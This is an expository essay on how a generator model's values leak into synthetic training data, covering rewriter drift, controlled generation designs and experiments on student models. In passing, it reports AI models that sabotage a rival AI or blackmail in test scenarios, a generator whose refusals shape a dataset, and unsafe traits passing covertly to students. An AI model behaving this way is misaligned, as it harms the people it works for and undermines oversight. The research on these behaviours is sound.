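Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, trained classifiers to predict authors' traits from their texts. The texts included Facebook posts by people who had completed a questionnaire on moral values, and speeches by 710 members of the US Congress. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite the texts, using neutral prompts such as "Rephrase the following text", and ran the same classifiers on the rewritten versions.

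After rewriting, the classifiers predicted stronger moral concerns (d = 0.61) and older authors (d = 1.09). They also labelled more authors as Democrats, even when the true author was a Republican (d = 1.35). The statistic d is the average shift divided by its standard deviation, and values above 0.8 count as large. These figures come mainly from GPT-3.5, but the other two models produced similar shifts. The researchers seem to have calculated d over repeated classifier runs, so it measures how consistent the shifts were more than how far any single text moved.

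Classifiers trained on unpolished writing may misread polished writing, so the rewrites did not necessarily express different morals. Either way, an auditor who measured values only after rewriting would get a different profile. A common check on meaning would not have revealed the problem, because 87% of the similarity scores between the embeddings of originals and rewrites were above 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. The rewrites also kept some traces of their authors. The F1 score for predicting an author's party fell from 0.664 to 0.591, still above the 0.490 expected from guessing.

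More recent models also shift opinions, as *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers asked nine models to improve social media posts while preserving their voice and meaning. They scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and excluded rewrites that switched sides. Google's Gemma 3 12B moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Since the topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, this may be partly a general shift towards positive wording. But across models and topics, the shift correlated at 0.41 with the opinion the rewriter expressed when asked directly, so a rewriter can apparently add its own values to the texts.

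The same paper includes a simple model of such shifts, which also shows what happens when one rewriter processes both datasets. It turns an opinion x into

f(x) = m x + (1 − m) ν,

where ν is the opinion that the rewriter leaves unchanged and m, between 0 and 1, is how much of the original opinion survives. The gap between two texts after rewriting is f(x_A) − f(x_B) = m (x_A − x_B). The rewriter's own position ν cancels out, but the gap shrinks. With m = 0.7, a gap of 0.20 becomes 0.14. If a different model rewrote each dataset, the two values of ν would not cancel, and a gap could appear where none existed.

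Even light editing can change the position a text takes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student wrote that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is close to the opposite. The models also received an expert's comments on each essay, which may have prompted some of the changes.

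Evidence about summaries is harder to interpret. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, had nine models write faithful summaries of news articles labelled left, centre or right. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, gave the best model's summaries the same label as the article only 44% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. However, Gemini's macro F1 on the full articles was only 0.433, so much of the mismatch could come from its judging errors.

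When models check whether rewriting has changed a text's stance, they may judge which side the text takes much more reliably than how strongly it takes it. In *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026), models wrote short arguments from a given position on a five-point scale, then identified the position from the argument alone. Across 112 propositions, none of the nine models recovered more than 70% of the positions with the default prompts. GPT-5.4 recovered 59.3%, but most of its errors turned "agree" into "agree strongly" or "disagree" into "disagree strongly". Merging the degrees of agreement and disagreement raises its score to 92.3%. The experiment did not test paraphrasing, so it is only indirect evidence about rewritten texts.

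### A procedure for an audit

1. **Fix the measurements.** On a separate sample, choose the values, the style features and the classifier. Decide which features are clearly style and which, like hedging, might carry a position.
2. **Label the originals.** Have people record the stance of a few hundred answers from each generator, along with how strongly each answer takes its side, without seeing which generator wrote it.
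3. **Rewrite with several models.** Use at least three rewriters from different families, and have each one process both datasets under the same instruction.
4. **Label the rewrites.** Have people label the rewritten versions of the same answers, without seeing the originals. Count the changes separately for each generator. If both generators favour a policy in 50% of answers, and a rewriter makes 10% of A's supporting answers neutral but 30% of B's, the shares become 45% and 35%. The rewriter has then created a gap of 10 points.
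5. **Check how much style remains.** Train a source classifier on the rewrites, and check the overlap of the style features used for matching or regression.
6. **Report every result.** Give the raw gap, the adjusted gaps and the gap for each rewriter, with intervals, and include any texts whose stance changed.

For the visa example, the report might look like this, with invented results for hedging and the rewriters.

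| Comparison | Gap between A and B | Supporting answers that became neutral (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 14 points | – |
| Adjusted for chattiness | 5 points | – |
| Adjusted for chattiness and hedging | 2 points | – |
| Rewriter 1 | 6 points | 3% / 3% |
| Rewriter 2 | 5 points | 4% / 5% |
| Rewriter 3 | 1 point | 45% / 20% |

Most of the raw gap goes away when style is held constant. Rewriters 1 and 2 changed few stances, and their results are close to that of the first adjustment, so a difference of about 5 points in the positions themselves is plausible, though its interval is wide. Rewriter 3's result is weak evidence against that difference, because the model neutralized nearly half of A's supporting answers. The drop from 5 points to 2 after adjusting for hedging could mean that the classifier misreads hedges or that B's answers take a more doubtful position on visas. The auditor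 would have to read B's hedged answers to find out.

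## Generating data with and without a written specification

Rewriting and matching start from finished text. A developer who can still generate new data can test more directly by changing one factor and keeping the rest fixed. The developer runs a generator twice on the same prompts with the same sampling settings, once with the written specification in its instructions and once without. Repeating both runs with a second generator produces four datasets.

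### The two-by-two design

Suppose the specification tells the model to consider people who are affected by a decision but have no say in it, such as a user's neighbours. The prompts are ordinary requests for advice. An auditor finds that the following shares of answers take such people into account.

| | Without the specification | With the specification | Added by the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
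| **Generator A** | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| **Generator B** | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| **Gap between A and B** | 20 points | 5 points | |

The specification adds twice as much for B as for A, so the gap between them falls from 20 points to 5. The size of this change is the same whether the auditor works along the rows or down the columns:

(55 − 40) − (50 − 20) = (55 − 50) − (40 − 20) = −15.

Statisticians call this quantity an interaction. If the specification added the same number of points for both generators, the interaction would be zero and the gap would stay at 20.

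With 1,000 answers in each dataset, the 95% interval is about 0.6 to 9.4 points for the remaining gap and about 9 to 21 points for the drop in the gap. These intervals treat all the answers as independent. Because the four datasets share their prompts, resampling whole prompts would usually give narrower intervals.

A gap can also shrink because shares can't exceed 100%. If a specification moved A from 90% to 99% and B from 70% to 97%, the gap would fall from 20 points to 2, mostly because of this limit. The odds that A expresses the value would still be 3.1 times B's, down from 3.9 times. When nearly every answer expresses a value, the auditor needs a finer measure, such as how much weight each answer gives it.

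In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) crossed models and specifications in much this way. They wrote twelve versions of a constitution describing one attitude to risk, and tested four models from the Qwen and Gemma families on choices between gambles. Every version gives the same numerical target, under which a coin flip for $100 is worth about as much as a guaranteed $38. The Qwen models chose the intended option more often than the Gemma models when no constitution was given, but all four models chose it at similar rates with one in the prompt.

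Few specifications define a value by a formula, so this is probably close to the best case for making generators agree. The two families also separated again when Dhoot and colleagues trained each model to behave as if the constitution were still in its prompt.

### What each subtraction measures

The table supports two kinds of subtraction, and only one of them can reveal leakage. Each measured share has up to three parts:

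measured share = default + error + effect.

The default is how often the generator would express the value without a specification. The error is how much the classifier overcounts or undercounts the value because of the generator's style. The effect is the change the specification causes, which is zero in runs without one.

Subtracting A's two runs gives

(default_A + error_A + effect_A) − (default_A + error_A) = effect_A.

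The subtraction cancels A's default values and the errors its style causes. The remaining 15 points measure the specification's effect on A and contain no information about leakage. A generator that went from 5% to 20% would give the same result as one that went from 40% to 55%.

The generator's values remain in the training data even when a developer reports that they "cancel out" of an estimate. The value appears in 55% of the answers from A that a student is trained on, and A would have expressed it in 40% with no specification.

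Subtracting B from A under the same specification gives

(default_A − default_B) + (error_A − error_B) + (effect_A − effect_B).

This contrast preserves differences between the generators' values, so it can reveal leakage. It also preserves differences in classifier error, and a 5-point error on A's style would account for the whole remaining gap in the example. A constant error does not affect the comparison of one generator's two runs.

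Even when the same generator produces both datasets, its style cancels out of the comparison only if the specification doesn't change it, and specifications can introduce new habits. A team at Google DeepMind put descriptions of desired traits in Gemini 3.1 Pro's instructions and used its answers to train Gemini 3 Flash. To teach "appropriate agency", the team generated examples in which the model asked for clarification of unclear questions. Gemini 3 Flash then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable individually, but the dataset contained too many of them.

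The team now looks for such patterns before training. A language model reads batches of conversations and lists recurring patterns, the team merges the lists, and a classifier counts each pattern in a larger sample. Openings that validated the user's feelings appeared in more than 20% of the data, as did openings that immediately agreed or disagreed with the user's premise.

Removing the answers with either pattern made that pattern less common in the student, but hardly changed how often the student confirmed a user's delusions. The openings don't seem to have caused that behaviour, at least. Running the same search on the data a generator produces with and without the specification would show which habits appear only with it, and a person could then decide whether each habit is style or part of the value.

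### Changing one model at a time

Many datasets come from several models, any of which could add its own values. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents about a constitution, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote questions that the constitution's rules applied to, and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, answered them with the constitution in its instructions. A developer who replaced all three models at once could not tell which one caused a difference.

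To test the model that writes the answers, the developer should replace only that model and reuse the same questions. If each model wrote its own questions, a difference in topics could look like a difference in values. Models favour different subjects and phrasings in the questions they write, as Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) noticed when they used three models to write test questions for *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*.

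Filtering can also change how often a value appears in the data. *It's Just a Small Weapon* kept only answers whose content and reasoning were consistent with the constitution, which makes sense for training but complicates an audit. Suppose generator A expresses a value in 400 of 1,000 answers, and a filter removes half of the other 600. The share rises from 40% to 400 / 700, or about 57%, although A has not changed. That increase is larger than the one the specification produced for A in the example above. The auditor should therefore measure the shares before and after filtering to see what the filter contributed.

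### Topics that the specification does not address

The 5-point gap in the first table would be weak evidence of leakage even with a perfect classifier. In the specification, the developer asked both generators to consider third parties, so A only supplied a little more of a value that the developer had requested. Leakage is easier to identify on a subject that the specification doesn't cover.

Suppose the same specification does not cover immigration, and another 1,000 prompts are about whether the country should issue more work visas. The shares of answers in favour might be as follows.

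| | Without the specification | With the specification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generator A** | 62% | 60% | −2 points |
| **Generator B** | 41% | 42% | +1 point |
| **Gap between A and B** | 21 points | 18 points | |

If the prompts and the specification had determined the answers, generators A and B would have supported more visas about equally often. They didn't, so at least one of them has added a lean of its own. A developer who had run only A would see a change of 2 points and might conclude that the dataset's answers on immigration were fine.

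The gap between the generators does not show which one has the lean, and it misses any lean they share. Adding a generator from another developer makes a shared lean less likely to go unnoticed. The auditor could also compare the generators' outputs with people's answers to the same prompts, but people have leanings too, and the auditor would have to choose whom to ask.

Deciding what a specification covers takes judgement. A general clause about presenting political questions even-handedly would cover work visas without mentioning them. A strong lean in either direction on visas would then go against the specification, which strengthens the case for leakage. At least two people should read the specification and sort the topics into covered, not covered and unclear before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, seeing a gap on a topic may tempt them to decide that the specification never covered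 it.

### When generators read a clause differently

Even when a specification covers a topic, two generators can each follow a reasonable reading of it and still disagree. Suppose it says that advice on public policy should be fair to everyone affected. One generator might include people abroad who want to work in the country, and recommend more work visas. Another might give priority to local workers whose wages could fall, and recommend fewer.

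Zhang and colleagues found many disagreements of this kind. They took pairs of values from a list Huang and colleagues compiled from Claude's conversations, and had models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting saying, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests, and Claude 4 Opus scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. The answers to more than 70,000 requests diverged substantially across most of the models.

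Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI, which trains its models to follow a single published model spec. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues had 26,295 requests on which those five disagreed strongly. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, itself one of the five, judged by majority vote whether the answers complied with the spec. All five models complied on 76.1% of 1,000 randomly chosen requests, but on only 17.9% of 1,000 requests where they disagreed strongly.

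The judges often disagreed as well. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of verdicts. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, showed moderate agreement beyond chance among all three, at 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the answer listed many other subjects but left those two out. o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out established theories was itself a failure of accuracy.

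Some disagreements came from gaps in the spec. When a user in danger asked how to build self-defence tools, all five OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others only refused. The judges found every answer compliant, so the spec did not determine how much help to give.

Zhang and colleagues got these results from requests they designed to be difficult, so ordinary prompts should produce less disagreement. The five OpenAI models had also learned the spec through training, whereas a generator in the two-by-two design reads it in the prompt. The study's comparison of companies is further from that design, because the developers had trained their models differently and with different guidelines. Claude models more often expressed "ethical responsibility", Gemini and Grok "emotional depth", and OpenAI's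 models "efficiency and resource optimization". This pattern suggests that the models' defaults differ, but it doesn't show how much of the difference one shared specification would remove.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested how much the choice of model matters when the text of a principle stays the same. Six models read pairs of answers and decided which answer each principle favoured, if it applied. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they chose the same answer about 73% of the time. A single model repeated its own earlier choice about 81% of the time. So about 19 of the roughly 27 points of disagreement between models would appear even when comparing a model with itself, and the other 8 are better evidence that models read principles differently. The principles came from language models trying to explain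 existing preferences, and many were vague, so a carefully written specification might produce more agreement.

Correcting for how strict each model is would not solve the problem. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared how broadly five models read 56 rules from a constitution. Most leaned towards broad readings on average, but the lean depended on the rule as well as the model.

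The second generator should come from a different company. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) argues that models from one family share biases, so their agreement does not show that a specification is clear. Disagreement within a family is still informative, as it was among the five OpenAI models.

An auditor can test whether two generators differ in how they interpret the clause or in their defaults by having each judge the other's answers against the clause. If A and B each accept the other's answers as compliant, both interpret the clause as permitting either position, and their defaults probably explain the gap between their answers. If each rejects the other's answers, they interpret the clause differently. The developer can then rewrite the clause to specify whose interests count and generate the answers again, which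 should mostly close a gap caused by the ambiguity.

This test is limited because a model's values may influence how it reads the specification. A generator that prioritizes local workers may read "everyone affected" as everyone in the country. It seems fair to call such a gap ambiguity while the wording supports both readings, since the developer can fix it by writing more clearly. If the gap persists once the wording supports only the intended reading, it seems fair to call it leakage.

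### A constitution and a handbook on careful work

Removing a specification takes away its values, but also its length and tone, which could affect how the generator writes. Researchers can address this by replacing the specification with a control document, a text that has no value content. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) describes two large datasets built this way, one from Claude's constitution and the other from an invented handbook on careful work.

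Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the handbook to match the constitution's structure and tone. Its section titles include "The four marks of careful work" and "Mistakes and spoiled work". It gives instructions for how to work, but contains nothing about ethics, honesty, harm, power, relations between people, or AI.

Claude Opus 5 then generated both datasets in four steps:

1. **Principles.** It extracted principles from individual sections of the document, guided by one sentence about the purpose of the dataset.
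2. **Scenarios.** It invented situations that put each principle under pressure.
3. **Drafts.** It wrote conversations in which a user asks for advice, and stories about an AI character that behaves as the document describes. For the conversations, it wrote a trial answer, used that answer to make the prompt more realistic, and discarded it. It then answered the new prompt with the relevant section in its instructions, and a fresh copy revised the answer to fit that section.
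4. **Scores and filters.** It scored each text from 0 to 10 for consistency with the document and for realism or quality. Low-scoring texts were dropped, along with any that mentioned Claude or Anthropic, contained placeholders or invented links, or repeated themselves.

The finished datasets were almost the same size.

| | Constitution | Careful-work handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the document | 39 sections, about 34,000 tokens | 42 sections, about 21,000 tokens |
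| Advice conversations | 1,960 | 1,995 |
| Stories | 16,321 | 16,294 |
| All texts | 18,281 | 18,289 |
| Tokens | 45.1 million | 45.8 million |

Lowet and Kurzeja also looked for stock phrases. In the constitution data, 33.6% of the system prompts (the background instructions at the start of a conversation) opened with "Deployment context:". The wording of their own template had caused this, so they changed the template and removed records until the label and similar phrases each appeared in fewer than 1%. In the handbook data, 60% of system prompts began with "This assistant...", compared with 11% in the constitution data. The researchers reduced this and four other patterns to the rates found in the constitution data.

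This stylistic trace came only partly from the generator. It also mattered less than you would expect from the percentage, because the students learned to predict the user messages, answers and stories but not the system prompts.

The datasets matched in form but still had very different vocabularies. Lowet and Kurzeja compared the 5,000 most common words in each dataset, on a scale where 1 means the lists are identical. The overlap between the datasets was 0.38 for conversations and 0.46 for stories, compared with 0.79 and 0.92 for two halves of the same dataset. A classifier that counted words could therefore tell the datasets apart easily, even though one model wrote nearly all of both.

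### What else differed between the two datasets

The paper describes the reference document as the only substantive difference between the two pipelines. Its appendix lists several others, some of which could matter for an audit:

- **Guiding sentence.** For the constitution, it described a behaviour to prevent: an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests. For the handbook, it described everyday practical help.
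- **Topics.** The constitution data centres on dilemmas, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal. The handbook data covers 43 everyday subjects, including cooking, gardening and home repair, and excludes conflicts between people.
- **Number of principles.** The constitution yielded 40 principles, each with 10 types of situation and 10 scenarios per type, for 4,000 scenarios. The handbook yielded only 25 principles, with 12 scenarios per type, for 3,000.
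- **Filtering.** Advice based on the constitution needed a score of at least 9 for consistency, against 8 for the handbook. Only 49% of the constitution's advice scenarios became finished conversations, compared with 67% of the handbook's.

Refusals account for some of the difference in filtering. Claude declined to draft about 10% of the constitution's advice prompts and 3% of the handbook's. The student is never trained on dilemmas that the generator refuses to write about, so the generator's values can shape a dataset through what it omits. Counting refusals by topic would reveal this effect, which measuring the values in the finished texts would miss.

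The difference in topics matters most when interpreting the comparison. In the two-by-two design, both runs answer the same prompts, so a generator's defaults appear in both and cancel. Here, one run answers questions about breaking rules and the other about gardening. If Claude tends to favour compromise in workplace disputes whatever its instructions, that tendency will show up in the constitution data and hardly at all in the handbook data, so it would look like an effect of the constitution.

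Lowet and Kurzeja also applied the subtraction to the student models. They trained a small set of extra parameters on each dataset, starting from the same initialization, and subtracted the handbook-trained parameters from the constitution-trained ones to remove what the two had in common. The constitution data generally made small open models safer, and the subtraction strengthened the effect. Because they used only one generator, they could not measure how much of the result came from Claude's own values.

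Students trained on the handbook data also changed. They refused far fewer harmless requests than before, even though the data had no deliberate value content. Lowet and Kurzeja relate this to earlier findings that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Another possible reason is that the handbook data mostly shows an AI doing whatever task it has, which could teach students to help more readily.

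This change affects the result of the subtraction. Suppose the constitution data raises a student's refusals by 5 points and the handbook data lowers them by 10. If the effects add, the subtracted version will refuse 15 points more often than the untrained student, and two thirds of that increase will come from reversing the handbook's effect. In the actual experiment, subtraction raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. Lowet and Kurzeja reported each dataset's effect against an untrained student, which shows how much each one contributes.

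### Choosing a control

The choice of control determines what a comparison with the specification can show.

| Control | What the comparison measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No document | The effect of adding the specification | Includes any effect of its length and tone |
| Unrelated text of the same length | The effect of the content and tone | The generator may ignore the text or refer to it oddly |
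| Matched document without values | Mostly the effect of the values | Topics can differ, and the control can have effects of its own |
| Opposite specification | The effect of choosing one set of values over the other | Has no neutral point |

**Using no document** is the easiest control to run, and it works well when the added instruction is short. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude respond to scenarios that tempted it to do something unethical, such as sabotaging a rival AI system. They trained a student on about 10,000 responses in which Claude resisted, and its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then added a few sentences about values to Claude's instructions and generated responses to the same kind of scenario, again keeping only those in which Claude resisted. They removed the added sentences before training, and the student trained on the best version of this data misbehaved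 about 3% of the time. Limiting every dataset to 8,000 responses gave similar results.

Claude did the right thing in both datasets, so labeling its decisions would not have distinguished them. Its reasons differed, because the responses generated with the added sentences discussed ethics more often. A value label could have detected this. Because Claude wrote both datasets, the improvement from 15% to 3% measures the instruction's effect, as does the difference between A's two runs in the first table.

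For large collections of documents, a baseline trained on no documents is harder to interpret. Kutasov and colleagues reduced a student model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI. They say they do not know which features of the stories were necessary, and that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked. Testing stories based on a different constitution, or on none, would help settle this. The format of the text can also matter. When the same researchers turned documents about the constitution into questions and answers, student models recalled the facts less well, although the gap between formats was smaller on open-ended questions.

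**Unrelated text** controls for the length of the prompt. For example, a developer could replace a constitution with an equally long dishwasher manual to test whether a generator writes differently just because its prompt is long. However, a manual is a poor match for a document about how to behave. A handbook like Lowet and Kurzeja's is a closer match, but it takes more work and could affect the results in more ways.

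**An opposite specification** keeps the subject the same and produces the largest contrast. Suppose generator A considers third parties in 55% of answers with the original specification, 40% with none and 10% with an opposite specification to consider only the user. The two specifications differ by 45 points, but the original raises the rate by only 15 points compared with no specification. Without the run that has no specification, a developer could easily overestimate the original's effect.

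An opposite version is also a good test of whether the content matters at all. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the hypothesis that AI agents trained on depictions of misaligned AI learn to misbehave. To test it, a developer could train one group of models on documents about misbehaving AI and another on documents about well-behaved AI. If both groups then behaved alike, the documents' message probably didn't cause the change in their behavior. If the developer compared the first group only with models trained on neither set, a change that either set would produce could be mistaken for an effect of the message.

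Google DeepMind's team had Gemini write two answers to each prompt, a preferred one with the trait description in its instructions and a rejected one without it, and trained the student on the pairs. Habits that appear in both answers should have little influence on the student. But the team also checked that the rejected answers did not fit the trait closely, which exaggerates the difference between Gemini's default behaviour and its behaviour with the description. These students were sometimes slightly better than those trained only on the preferred answers, but not consistently, and the team decided the method was not worth the trouble.

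None of these controls can detect leakage with a single generator. The best design for detecting it would give two generators from different companies the same prompts, including some on topics outside the specification, and run each generator once with the specification and once with a matched document that has no value content. Unlike Lowet and Kurzeja's experiment, it would use the handbook with the constitution's own dilemmas, so that each generator's defaults had the same chance to appear in both runs. A developer who is worried about leakage and can do only two runs should use two generators with the specification and leave the run without the specification for later.

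## Training students to see what they inherit

A lean in a dataset matters mainly because a student model might learn it, and labelling the data can't show whether it will. The student may ignore the lean, exaggerate it, or learn something the classifiers didn't measure. To find out, a developer can train copies of one student on different versions of the data and compare the positions they take.

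### Three versions of one dataset

Suppose a generator has written a training set in which 80% of the answers about work visas favour issuing more. The developer keeps the original and makes two altered versions. For the style-normalised version, another model rewrites every answer in the same plain style without changing its position. For the stance-balanced version, the generator answers some prompts again in its own style but from the opposite side, until half of the answers on each issue are in favour and half are against.

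Identical copies of a student model then train on the three versions, one copy per version, with the same prompts, order and settings. Afterwards, the trained copies and an untrained copy answer new questions about visas. Suppose the untrained copy favours more visas in 50% of its answers, and the copy trained on the original data does so in 65%. The other two trained copies help to explain the 15-point rise. Here are five possible results for them.

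| Student of the style-normalised data | Student of the stance-balanced data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 51% | The positions in the answers caused the rise |
| 51% | 64% | The style caused it, or the rewriter changed more than style |
| 58% | 57% | Both contributed |
| 51% | 51% | The student learned the position only from answers in the generator's style |
| 64% | 64% | Something else caused it |

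Before attributing the second result to style, the developer should have people check whether the rewrites changed any positions. The developer should also check the classifier on each student's answers, because students pick up their generator's style and the three students will write differently.

The "something else" in the last row could be a new willingness to take sides. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes models that changed many of their political answers after training on opinions about sports teams, though in no clear partisan direction. Before training, the models tended to deny having any beliefs. The data contained only firm opinions, so they may have learned to express some. Training another student on firm opinions about a harmless subject would show how much of any rise comes from this willingness.

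Two students trained on the same data can also differ by chance if their training used different random seeds. If the scores of such students have a standard deviation of 3 points and the developer trains three students per version, the difference between two versions' average scores has a standard error of 3 × √(2/3) ≈ 2.4 points. A gap of 5 points would then be only about two standard errors.

### Measuring a student's values

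Bhatia and colleagues measured values in a way that suits this test. For a topic T, such as immigration, they define a student's value as a vector of expected stance probabilities:

v(T) = average of [p(support), p(neutral), p(oppose)],

where the average runs over many questions on the topic and several answers to each. A student with the vector [0.30, 0.60, 0.10] on immigration is mostly neutral, but supports it three times as often as it opposes it. Subtracting the vector before training from the vector afterwards gives the change in each stance.

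The questions came from PRISM, for which people from 75 countries wrote prompts about values. GPT-4o rephrased the prompts as questions, and the researchers sorted them by topic and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, the death penalty and religion. Students answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability of each stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its judgements and agreed with 92%. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers.

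The students were small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Some trained on WildChat and others on Alpaca. To profile the datasets, the researchers searched each for texts that resembled their questions and had GPT-4o label each text's stance. It labelled 72.3% of the WildChat texts neutral and 67% of the Alpaca texts supportive.

The students became more like their training data. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised the same model's neutral share by only 0.01 and its support by 0.15.

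So two copies of one model ended up with different positions because of their training data. But this comparison can't separate the effect of the generators' values from that of other differences between the datasets. WildChat has over five times as many examples as Alpaca, its prompts come from real users, and most of its neutral texts seem to be refusals. Bhatia and colleagues also trained students only on the two original datasets, without the rewritten and balanced versions that the three-version test requires.

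### Political support or agreeableness?

Alpaca's 67% could reflect political values or a habit of being positive about any topic. Bhatia and colleagues point to the second explanation, noting that synthetic instruction data often leans towards agreeable answers. Some of their topics, such as "work-life balance and fair labor rights", are also easy to support.

The death penalty is a useful test, because a liberal generator would tend to oppose it and an agreeable one would tend to support it. The paper doesn't give a student's position on it after Alpaca, but later results set a lower limit. When an Alpaca student trained further on answers that supported the listed topics, its opposition to the death penalty fell by 0.36, so it must have been at least 0.36 beforehand. Training in the other direction lowered its support for gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights by 0.53. (The paper prints identical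 changes for a Llama and a Qwen student, so one set is presumably a mistake, but the reasoning holds for whichever model the figures describe.)

This student was therefore more agreeable about some things than others, but those leanings may have come from pre-training rather than from Alpaca.

The same figures also cast doubt on the labels. By the same reasoning, the student's "support" on the topic given to the classifier only as "racism" was at least 0.28. The student is unlikely to have endorsed racism in more than a quarter of its answers, so GPT-4o probably counted some answers in favour of fighting racism as support. It may have made similar mistakes when labelling Alpaca. Overall, the 67% seems to reflect a positive manner, helped by the wording of the topics, more than a set of political convictions.

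Reversed questions would give a clearer answer. Suppose a student says yes to "Should the country admit more immigrants?" 80% of the time, and yes to "Should the country admit fewer immigrants?" 60% of the time. If a is the first share and b the second, then

lean = (a − b) / 2 = 10 points,
agreeableness = (a + b) / 2 − 50 = 20 points.

The student slightly favours immigration, but its tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes is much stronger. The first question alone would have suggested a 30-point lean.

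### Preference pairs that differ in style or stance

The clearest separation of style from values in Bhatia and colleagues' work comes from preference training. One of their three algorithms, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

−log σ( β [ log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ] ).

Here y_w is the chosen answer to prompt x, y_l is the rejected one, π is the student, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the student from before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the student makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If both answers favour more visas and the chosen one is longer, the student can lower the loss by writing longer answers without changing its position. If the answers differ only in which side they take, the student has to move towards the chosen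 side to lower the loss.

Pairs in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF are mostly of the first kind. Bhatia and colleagues trained students on both datasets and describe the changes in values as minimal, which slightly understates the changes from UltraFeedback. Training on it raised support for action on climate change by 0.01 with DPO, 0.20 with PPO (proximal policy optimization) and 0.27 with SimPO (simple preference optimization). The last two increases exceed the rise in support for immigration that Alpaca produced.

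However, nearly all of these gains came from a drop in neutral answers. On the three topics reported in detail, neither support nor opposition fell by more than 0.03 with any algorithm. The students did not switch sides, but they may have learned to refuse or hedge less often.

The researchers then trained students on their 9,453 pairs of deliberately opposed answers. They marked the supporting answer as chosen for some students and reversed the marks for others. Both groups saw the same text, so a style habit shared by both answers in a pair cannot explain a difference between the groups. The table gives the results for the Llama model that had first trained on WildChat.

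| Algorithm | Immigration: rise in support / rise in opposition | Abortion: rise in support / rise in opposition |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.53 / 0.46 | 0.84 / 0.90 |
| SimPO | 0.15 / 0.02 | 0.43 / 0.00 |
| PPO | 0.00 / 0.08 | −0.01 / 0.01 |

The first number in each cell is for the student that learned to prefer supporting answers, and the second is for the student that learned to prefer opposing ones. With DPO, an almost entirely neutral student moved to either side of the abortion debate depending on which answer in each pair was marked as preferred. Training on the same pairs with PPO had little effect.

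Bhatia and colleagues explain PPO's result by its penalty for moving away from the starting model. That can't be the whole explanation, because PPO did change the student that started from Alpaca. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, that student's opposition rose by 0.37, compared with 0.26 under DPO. PPO rewards answers that the student writes itself, so a student that almost never takes sides may produce too few opinions for PPO to reward.

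### Rewriting and balancing in practice

An experiment by Tang and Yen comes closest to the style-normalised version. They trained two copies of Qwen3-32B in opposite directions, one to accept a risk of harm to people for a business goal and the other to avoid it. Both copies and the original model answered the same science and general reasoning questions. Three smaller models then rewrote the answers, and students trained on the correct ones.

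In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding copy still avoided harm more often than the student of the harm-accepting copy. For one student, Granite 4.1 8B, the gap was about 23 points without rewriting and 22, 15 or 7 points with it, depending on the rewriter. The answers contained no positions on harm, so there were none to balance. A value that passes through unrelated data in this way would produce the result in the last row of the three-version test.

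The rewriters also affected the students. When another student, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on rewritten answers from the original Qwen3-32B, its rate of avoiding harm fell by 14.5 points when a Ministral model had rewritten them and rose by 18.6 points when a Granite model had. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a student trained on insults about dolphins came to like dolphins because a dolphin-loving model had paraphrased the insults. Here too, it is safer to put two generators' data through the same rewriter before comparing their students.

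A matched control can also rule out style as the cause of an inherited trait. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), the control teachers wrote in the same form as teachers with an unwanted trait, but the control teachers' students stayed near the baseline in multi-turn conversations.

For stance-balanced data, the best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who varied one group's share of the survey answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They scored each student by

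agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of its answers that match each group's majority. A score of 0.5 means that the student sides with both groups equally often.

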